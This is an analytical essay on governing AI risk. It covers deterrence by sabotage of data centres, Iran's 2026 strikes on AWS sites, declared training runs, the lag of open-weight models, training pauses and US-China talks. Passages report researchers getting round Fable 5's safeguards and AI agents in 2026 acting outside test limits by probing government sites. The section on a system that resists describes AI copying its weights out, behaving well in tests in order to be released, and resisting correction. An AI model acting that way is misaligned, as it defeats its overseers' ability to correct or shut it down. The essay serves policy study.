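Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. In an essay for TIME in March 2023, he called for a treaty to shut down all large chip clusters and cap the computing power that anyone, including militaries, could use to train an AI system. The cap would fall as algorithms improved, and governments would track every chip sold. If a country outside the treaty built a large cluster, he wanted members to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

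If a training run would kill everyone, as he assumes, then his conclusion follows, because a war that some people survive would be better. Governments that think the danger is smaller or further away don't have this reason to risk a war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects states to use force even without a treaty. It predicts that rival states will sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper was published.

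Hendrycks and colleagues begin their argument with AI systems that do AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. The country that ran the process might gain weapons that nobody else could match, or it might lose control of its system. Either outcome would endanger its rivals, so they would try to stop the project before it finished.

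Hendrycks and colleagues think a country could monitor and destroy a rival's AI data centres. It could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or damage chips so that the finished model performed poorly. Training runs often go wrong anyway, which would help to hide the sabotage. If that failed, the country could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a very large data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building one above ground, and could bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars. They argue that a government that understood this would not start a race for AI dominance.

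In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true. For simplicity, he makes the United States the leader and China the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

| Claim | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
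| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence | Automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one | Chinese nuclear weapons might still deter an attack | 70% |
| China would then sabotage American projects, delaying them by at least six months | Governments take great risks to survive | China would fear retaliation, or expect to catch up | 60% |
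| The United States would back down | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China | Training might continue in protected or scattered sites | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgements, but they show that several things have to go right for the threat to work. The 25% may leave out the best outcome, because Delaney's second claim requires an actual attack. If the threat were convincing enough, the United States might never start the race and China would not need to attack.

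### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research organisation, and his colleagues doubt that the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a country would lose its AI project whether it gave in or was attacked, so it might as well press on. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would still force a determined country to spend heavily on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. This is a large concession, because the threat would then slow a race rather than prevent it. Protection also makes later attacks harder, as Iran showed when it put an enrichment plant under a mountain.

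It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Delaney notes that a country could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja say the trigger should be fully automated AI research. They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger. Their example is that nobody knows how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested the limit.

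Vague threats can deter, but the proposed trigger, AI systems directing research, is very hard to see from outside. Satellites can show how large a data centre is and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether people or AI systems are directing the research inside. AI already assists with such research, and its share could grow gradually until the human part hardly mattered.

Deterrence by sabotage depends on AI progress being fast enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to respond. If progress became very fast, rivals might notice too late. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, which would leave time to act. Delaney points out that very slow progress would also undermine deterrence, because China could keep up and would have no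 reason to attack.

A country might also hide its project or divide the training among many places. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. This describes today's sites well, but the argument would be weaker if training became cheaper or more dispersed.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal, and that agreed warnings and a known order of escalation would reduce it. A frightened government might indeed attack even without a theory of deterrence. But they compare their proposal to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

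The attacks most likely to work are also the most dangerous. Cyberattacks are already common, and a developer can often recover from them. The most extreme option on Delaney's list is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States, which could destroy electronics across much of the continent. He thinks that might set AI development back by years, but it would also be an act of nuclear war.

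Barnett and Scher of MIRI note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that AI companies would need security good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but poor enough for foreign governments to watch their projects and disrupt them. It would be hard for any company to maintain this balance. A foreign government that can break in to damage a model may also prefer to steal it.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

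On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes the attacks as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict.

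The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage, according to an AWS statement quoted by Fortune (2026). AWS divides each region into separate zones so customers can keep working if one fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the UAE lost two of its three zones at once, which standard backup plans had not allowed for. Kahn reports that banking, payments and delivery apps suffered outages across the region.

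Recovery took far longer than the attack. AWS's Bahrain region went completely offline in April after losing a second zone. At the end of that month, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, found no independent confirmation.

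On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) adds that most customers had already moved to other regions, many by restoring backups.

Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain attack was deliberate and linked it to such sites' support for the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American armed forces use AWS and, according to news reports, used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran. Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and no outside party has established whether the attacks interrupted any military work. The stated motive was to weaken an enemy in wartime, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying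 to slow the development of AI.

The strikes support Hendrycks and colleagues on one point, that an attacker can disable a data centre cheaply. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) contrasts the low cost of drones with the price of potential targets such as the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the UAE, which Iran threatened in April but did not attack. Most data centres have fences and cameras to keep out intruders on the ground, but their chillers and generators often stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote *The Compute Coalition*, told a newspaper that destroying some chillers can shut down an entire site.

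The attacks also made building in the Gulf riskier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance there rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that UAE officials have raised the possibility of underground data centres. It also reports that OpenAI has not signed a lease at a planned 5,000 MW complex more than a year after agreeing to take part. The war may not be the only reason for the delay.

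The damage to these sites does not show that an attacker could stop AI development. No report suggests that anyone was training a leading model there, and most of the sites' customers carried on elsewhere. To halt American AI, a rival would have to hit many large sites inside a nuclear-armed country. Developers also save copies of a model during training, and if they store these at another site, an attack would erase only the training done since the last copy.

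Developers could also rebuild after an attack. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major American data centre typically takes about 24 months from approval to running its first chips, and OpenAI switched on the first part of its Abilene data centre in 13 months. If replacement chips were available, even a very successful attack might delay a developer by only a year or two, similar to the longest estimates of how far the 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme. Destroying chip factories would do more lasting damage, but existing chips would keep working, and the loss would affect electronics worldwide.

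One objection Delaney lists to the sabotage theory is that missile attacks on civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. That objection is weaker since March 2026, when Iran attacked data centres from the air in the first days of a war. The attacks also cast doubt on the idea that governments would try the milder forms of sabotage first, in order of severity. A peacetime attack on an American or Chinese site would still be a much bigger step.

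### Declaring large training runs

A data centre's size and power lines make it an easy target, but they also make it easier to monitor. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register of AI chips and a duty for developers and cloud companies to report large training runs. Barnett and Scher go further and propose building an "off switch", the technical and legal means for governments to jointly halt dangerous AI work if they ever agreed to. They prefer this to threats of sabotage, which they think carry a high risk of war.

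In a more modest example, Daley describes an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. Declared runs could go ahead under monitoring, so neither country would have to stop developing AI, but each would have less reason to fear a surprise.

Both governments would require AI developers, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if they did not match. It would also have to catch developers who split a training run among several companies or countries to stay below the limit. The two governments would agree in advance what counted as a serious violation and how to respond, for example by adding inspections or restricting access to each other's markets.

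The inspectors would have to work during training, because if they discovered a secret run only after the developer had finished and copied the model, it would be too late to prevent anything.

Daley thinks such an agreement is plausible if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A leader that expected lasting dominance would gain little from warning its rival. Hendrycks and colleagues base their theory on the possibility of such dominance, so if they are right, the leading country has the least reason to declare its training runs. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would give it one, because governments will not hurry to build a verification system without a strong incentive. That is possible, but a government that feared an attack might hide its data centres instead.

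Better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach because it also reveals secrets, as nuclear inspections do. Even if each report showed only that a data centre had stayed below the agreed limit, a long series of them might reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments, and records of breakdowns could reveal how reliable a country's computers were. Analysts with good AI tools could combine these clues with satellite pictures, job advertisements and records of chip deliveries.

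Declarations might also help an attacker. Satellites can already find large data centres, but a declaration would show which one was training an advanced model and when. Before March 2026, a government might have dismissed this risk as remote.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect data centres. An AI inspector would examine the code and commands inside and report only whether the owner was keeping the agreement. Daley mentions recent research that measured and reduced unwanted disclosure, but only in six narrow verification tasks. Both governments would also have to trust the AI inspector, which might be as hard as trusting a human one.

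Technology can't determine how much doubt a government should accept. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During nuclear test ban talks, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was, and opponents treated the worst case as a reason to reject a ban. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise cite every imaginable way of hiding a training run as a reason to reject it.

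Daley wants the two countries to test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions become fixed. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests and developed ideas that went into the 1996 test-ban treaty, but its work took two decades. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, partly because training compute will not remain a good measure of danger. A model can already gain new abilities after training by using more compute to work through a problem, which a rule about training runs would not cover.

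## AI models: copying, cheaper training and the time available to act

Inspectors can count chips and missiles can destroy them, but a finished model is a file of weights, and the options for controlling it depend mainly on who holds that file. When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet.

In June 2026 a US government order quickly led to the shutdown of two hosted AI models. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic was ordered to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could not reliably identify foreign customers, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says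 the government's letter did not explain the security concern, and argues that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Amazon researchers had reported the weakness after getting round Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to find flaws in software. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted its controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic could take these steps only because every request passed through its servers.

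Anthropic said that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Moonshot had published the weights of the previous version, K2.6, in April, so anyone could download them, and no government could have ordered every copy switched off.

| Where the weights are | What the developer can still do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company only | Stop every copy | Anything the model did during tests |
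| On the company's servers, for customers | Stop every copy, add filters, trace misuse | Answers that customers already have |
| Published | Stop offering the file, publish a safer version | Copies that other people hold |
| Stolen | Improve its security | The thief's copy, which it may not know about |

Being able to withdraw a model is different from being able to undo the harm it causes. If someone uses a hosted model to steal hospital records, switching the model off won't return the records. If someone uses an open-weight model to find a software flaw, the software's maker can still repair the flaw, though the model remains in circulation. Because published weights can't be recalled, whether or not the damage is repaired, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

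### How far open models trail closed ones

The most capable models are usually closed, meaning that their developers do not release the weights. The research group Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind, using a single score for each model that combines many test results. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it identified the best open-weight model available and the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

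"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot practise on, and that companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the true lag may be nearer eight months than four.

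Estimates for cyberattack skills are similar. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an unguarded model of similar skill. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability so far, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the usual lag held for those two models, defenders had until between August and November.

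The lag describes developers who train and publish their own models. Someone who stole the weights of a leading model would have no lag. The lag could grow if the main publishers stopped publishing. OpenAI and Google publish some of their weaker models, but many of the main publishers are Chinese, so the United States could not stop publication alone.

### The shrinking cost of the same capability

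A government could try to prevent publication by controlling who can train a dangerous model. That works best while training needs a large data centre. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about one and a half times Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so the developer needs about 32,000 chips to train the model in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a town.

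Better algorithms reduce that number. If efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year, the number of chips needed after *y* years is

N = C / (s × t × rʸ)

where *C* is the original compute, *s* the useful speed of one chip and *t* the length of the run in seconds. Researchers disagree about *r*, so the table tries three values. The last column gives an existing model that took a roughly similar amount of compute.

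| Gain in efficiency per year | Compute needed after three years | Chips | Power | Similar training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 1,200 | 1.7 MW | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 150 | 210 kW | Google's Gemma 2 9B (2024) |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | About 8 | 11 kW | Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini (2024) |

The developer still needs a small data centre at the slowest rate, but at the fastest would need only eight chips in an office, drawing about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Whether inspectors have anything to look for therefore depends on which value of *r* is assumed.

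Epoch's data allow a rough check. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher 21 months later with less than a sixth of that, which implies that training efficiency improved by a factor of nearly three a year. The same calculation gives a factor of about 15 a year for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from 2025, and more than 100 a year for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released five months apart.

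A hundredfold gain every year is hard to believe, so these comparisons must reflect more than better algorithms. Outsiders have to estimate the compute used to train closed models. Some companies are better at training than others, and a developer can save compute by training its model on a stronger model's answers. The open models may also look better on public tests than they are. But a government worried about a secret project would care about the total reduction in compute, whatever its source.

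Memory also limits the eight chips in the last row, but the formula leaves it out. During training, the chips have to hold both the model and the working figures for adjusting it. With common methods, this takes about 16 bytes for each number in the model. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion numbers, so it would need about 3.8 terabytes, or 47 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Engineers can move some of this data into cheaper memory, but that slows training. Memory stops being an obstacle only if better algorithms also make the model smaller.

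A legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on training would have to drop within three years to about the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3 to keep pace with the slowest rate in the table. At the fastest rate, it would have to drop below the amount Microsoft used to train a deliberately small model, and governments would be policing universities and start-ups.

The most capable systems, however, keep growing. A company that wants to lead can spend the savings from better algorithms on a stronger model, so it still needs a huge data centre. Controls on large data centres could therefore slow new dangerous abilities for many years, though they could not keep any particular ability scarce for long.

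Splitting a training run among several sites would make it harder to find. Normally the chips exchange their adjustments to the model after every step, so a slow connection leaves them idle. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in several of its own data centres, linked by fast private networks. Other developers have each site train alone for many steps and then average the results, which works over ordinary internet connections. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters this way, on chips in several countries. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the run in the example.

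Small runs of this kind do not prove that anyone could train a leading model the same way. But falling costs and dispersed training would reinforce each other. If the example needed only 1,200 chips, ten sites could share the work, each drawing about 170 kilowatts, which an inspector might easily overlook.

### Slow laws and short pauses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Act became law in 2024. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. Between March 2023 and April 2026 alone, AI models gained about 33 points on Epoch's index, roughly four times the current gap between open and closed models.

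The order against Fable 5 took effect in hours, so governments can act in the time available if they already have the power. But decisions made that quickly may be poorly reasoned. If Anthropic's account is right, officials cut off hundreds of millions of people over an ability that other models already offered. The company says it would support a legal power to block unsafe models, as part of a "transparent, fair, clear" process. Such a law would take time to write, but officials could then use it quickly.

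AI companies have also stopped work voluntarily. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had acted outside the limits of their tests. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted development twice in three months. The second pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used it to fix security weaknesses and cut off internet access for training its leading models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems.

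These pauses took place, unlike the six-month pause that thousands of people called for in 2023. OpenAI stopped expensive work while its competitors carried on, and it expects to do so again. But it decided for itself when it was safe enough to resume. A pause at a leading company delays its next model but doesn't affect open-weight models that already exist.

In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower development. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which it could do alone. Reuters reported that OpenAI also asked for mandatory national rules. Neither company has promised to give up its main product, whereas DuPont promised in 1988 to give up CFCs.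 Legislators will still find it easier to pass a law that the largest companies have publicly requested.

President Trump has refused to legislate for a slowdown. He told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described the accord as self-policing. It is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

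A separate White House scheme, also voluntary, reviews some closed models for cyber risks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the scheme reportedly does not yet cover open-source models. If so, officials are checking models that a company could still withdraw, but not open-source models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

### What the United States and China have agreed

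The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in September 2026, along with a direct channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

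After that meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports no definition of "major" and no way to check compliance. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a more general account, saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

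An incident channel could save hours in a crisis. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power company in the other, a call might prevent retaliation against a government that had not ordered the attack. But these agreements do not limit what either country may train or publish. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met.

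The two governments also disagree about publication and global rules. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi wants more international cooperation but also encourages other countries to use open-source AI and has proposed an open-source community for the BRICS states. A treaty against publishing dangerous weights would require Trump to accept an international rule and Xi to restrict some of the open-source AI he promotes.

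Trump's reason for refusing to slow down is common. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) models this reasoning as a game between two countries, using invented payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Your country holds back | 3 for you, 3 for the rival | 0 for you, 4 for the rival |
| Your country races | 4 for you, 0 for the rival | 2 for you, 2 for the rival |

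Each country gets more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this table leaves out the dangers of the race itself. A hurried developer might lose control of its system, or a frightened rival might start a war to stop it. They also doubt that the first country to build such a system could dominate the rest.

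Suppose these dangers cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Holding back is now better if the rival also holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races, so each country's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. Shared testing methods and incident reports could affect those expectations, even without binding limits. They would do little to persuade a leader who still thinks racing alone is worth 4, and Trump's remarks suggest he does.

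### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most of this effort is aimed at the wrong problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They want governments to address catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover from it.

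"AI as Normal Technology" starts from the difference between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. Electricity took nearly 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers could not safely let them learn from crashes. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

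AI adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this, together with regulation, to keep AI out of the most consequential decisions until it is reliable.

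They believe that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from its use, so fast progress in the laboratory matters less than it seems. In their view, drastic restrictions would make things worse, since the likely harms are familiar ones such as inequality. The Fable 5 order gives their warning some support, because a great many people lost a tool for 19 days and it isn't clear that anyone was safer.

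Narayanan and Kapoor describe how widely people use a technology, but dangerous abilities can spread without wide use. A hospital can't rely on a tool that misses two thirds of its cases, but a criminal can do very well with a hacking tool that fails that often, because failed attempts have few consequences and one success may be enough. Criminals also don't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce. Slow adoption may even help them if the hospital takes years to install defences against a method that attackers pick up in a week.

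Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that attackers move faster than defenders and that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities.

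Who is right probably depends on the kind of attack. A software company with a good AI model can repair a flaw within days and send the repair to every customer, well inside a lag of four to eight months. A hospital with twenty-year-old equipment may need years. Vaccines and air filters against a new pathogen also take a long time to reach everyone. Resilience is necessary in all these cases because nobody can recall published weights. In the slower cases, it will not be ready in time unless somebody also delays publication.

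### If the system itself resists

Resilience, pauses and recalls depend on the AI system not trying to defeat them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the worry that it might, because a system with almost any goal could pursue that goal better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. A system whose goals differed from its designers' might therefore seek power and resist correction, even if no one had asked it to.

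Such a system could make an otherwise reversible release irreversible by copying its own weights to computers outside the company, since switching off the company's servers would then not stop it. It might also behave well during tests because it had worked out that good results would lead to its release. Unlike a pathogen, it could deliberately change its methods in response to what the defenders did.

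Narayanan and Kapoor reject this picture. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI, with supervising it becoming a growing share of human work. If they are right, the delays in ordinary adoption also leave time to correct mistakes. Slow adoption would offer no protection if they are wrong and a company loses control of its AI before selling anything.

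Some of the 2026 incidents happened during training and testing, which counts against the view that risk comes mainly from use by customers. They do not settle the question, because an agent that oversteps its instructions does not necessarily have lasting power as a goal, and OpenAI's staff were still able to stop the work. An escaped system would need chips to run on, so records of who owns large numbers of them could help investigators find it. Those records would become less useful as capable models came to need fewer chips.

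## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the five older hazards, leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals came closest to disappearing. Governments have destroyed the declared stocks of chemical weapons but have not stopped all use. They have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without abolishing them, and they have banned biological weapons without a good way to check compliance. The table lists these outcomes beside the features that might explain them. The weapons have no clear first warning, so their response lags start from early attempts at control: the Hague declaration of 1899 for chemical weapons, the Baruch Plan of 1946 for nuclear weapons and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 for biological weapons.

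| Hazard | Physical vulnerability | Reversibility | Diffusion | Response lag | Substitutes | Producers | Visibility of harm | Distinguishability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | High: a few additive plants | Blood lead fell within years; brain damage and lead in soil remain | Narrow | 51 years to a national limit, 48 more to the last sale | Good from the start | A handful, finally one | Low until scientists measured it | High: a sample from any pump | Gone from roads |
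| Ozone-depleting chemicals | High: large chemical plants | Slow: Antarctic recovery around 2066 | Narrow | 4 years to the first bans, 32 more to the end of legal CFC production | Companies found them use by use | Fewer than 20 main CFC makers | Low, then a hole in satellite pictures | High: air samples | Production nearly over |
| Chemical weapons | High for factories, low for shells | Gas disperses; injuries and buried shells remain | Wide among states, some armed groups | 98 years to a ban on ownership, 26 more to destroy declared stocks | Other weapons | Eight declared owners, thousands of chemical plants | High in use, low in storage | Low for a factory, high for a sample | Large stocks gone, some use continues |
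| Nuclear weapons | High for fuel plants, lower if buried | States can dismantle bombs, but not undo a nuclear war | Slow | 22 years to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, no end date | Poor, except an ally's protection | Nine states | Very high since Hiroshima | Low without inspectors | Few owners, about 12,000 warheads |
| Biological weapons and pathogens | Very low | None once a contagious germ spreads, unless a vaccine ends it | Wide | 50 years to a ban on ownership, still no inspectors | Other weapons for armies, few for researchers | Few states, thousands of laboratories | Outbreaks are visible, their origin often is not | Very low | Little known use in war, but secret programmes and leaks |
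| AI | High for data centres, none for copied models | A company can withdraw a hosted model, not a published one | Open models trail by months | No binding global limit yet | For some narrow tasks | A few leaders, many followers | Mixed | Low: one model does both | Undecided |

### Finding a facility and destroying it

How easily a hazard's factories could be bombed does not explain why it was contained. Any air force could have destroyed the plants that made lead additives or CFCs, but none had a reason to, and neither product declined because of attacks or threats. The big reductions in chemical weapons came from owners who destroyed their own stocks while inspectors watched.

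Large facilities helped in a different way, because outsiders could find them. Inspectors can monitor an enrichment plant for decades, but bombing it often ends the inspections. After the June 2025 attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA, and nobody outside the country could confirm where its enriched uranium was. In Iraq, six weeks of bombing missed the main biological weapons plant. Inspectors found evidence of it by adding up the country's imports, and had it demolished.

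So physical vulnerability has mattered more for detecting facilities than for destroying them, with at least one exception. Syria is not known to have built another reactor since Israel bombed the one at al-Kibar in 2007. But that reactor was a single unfinished building, and Syria depended on foreign help to replace it. An AI company with chips on order and copies of its models in another city could recover much more easily.

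Violations can sometimes be detected without finding the site responsible. Chemists used air samples to trace illegal CFC-11 emissions to eastern China without knowing which factories were involved. By contrast, a large AI data centre is easy to find, but satellite images can't show what its chips are computing.

### Damage that does not heal

Both the best-controlled and the worst-controlled hazards can cause permanent harm. Lead damages a child's brain for life and CFCs stay in the air for decades, yet governments phased both out. Nobody can recall a contagious germ once it is released, and the treaty against germ weapons is the weakest of those compared here. Knowing that a mistake would be permanent does not give a regulator inspectors, measuring devices or substitutes.

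Fear of permanent harm can still persuade people to act sooner. Biologists paused their gene-splicing experiments in 1974 partly because they feared an escaped microbe might spread beyond anyone's control. But when Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would be everywhere before anyone noticed the poisoning, sales still resumed the next year.

Irreversibility matters most for when regulation has to start. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, describes regulators as usually acting late, cleaning up after millions of dirty cars are already on the road. The article adds that this counts as success only if the environment doesn't collapse in the meantime. It didn't collapse from leaded petrol or CFCs, and although regulators started late, stopping their use still prevented most of the harm that would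 have followed. A rule against publishing dangerous model weights would have to be in place before the weights were released, because publication can't be reversed.

The hazard also determines how complete control has to be. The research group AI Impacts points out in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that the risk from most past technologies grew with how much of the technology there was. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two power stations are about twice as bad as one. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, rules as effective as those for nuclear power would still not be enough.

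### Few producers, many users

Hundreds of millions of people used leaded petrol and CFCs, but very few companies made them. In *Interview with Susan Solomon* (Drollette, 2023), Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who led a 1986 expedition to study the ozone hole, says perhaps 15 companies made CFCs. Governments could therefore cut off the supply to shops by dealing with the manufacturers, without having to persuade every refrigerator owner.

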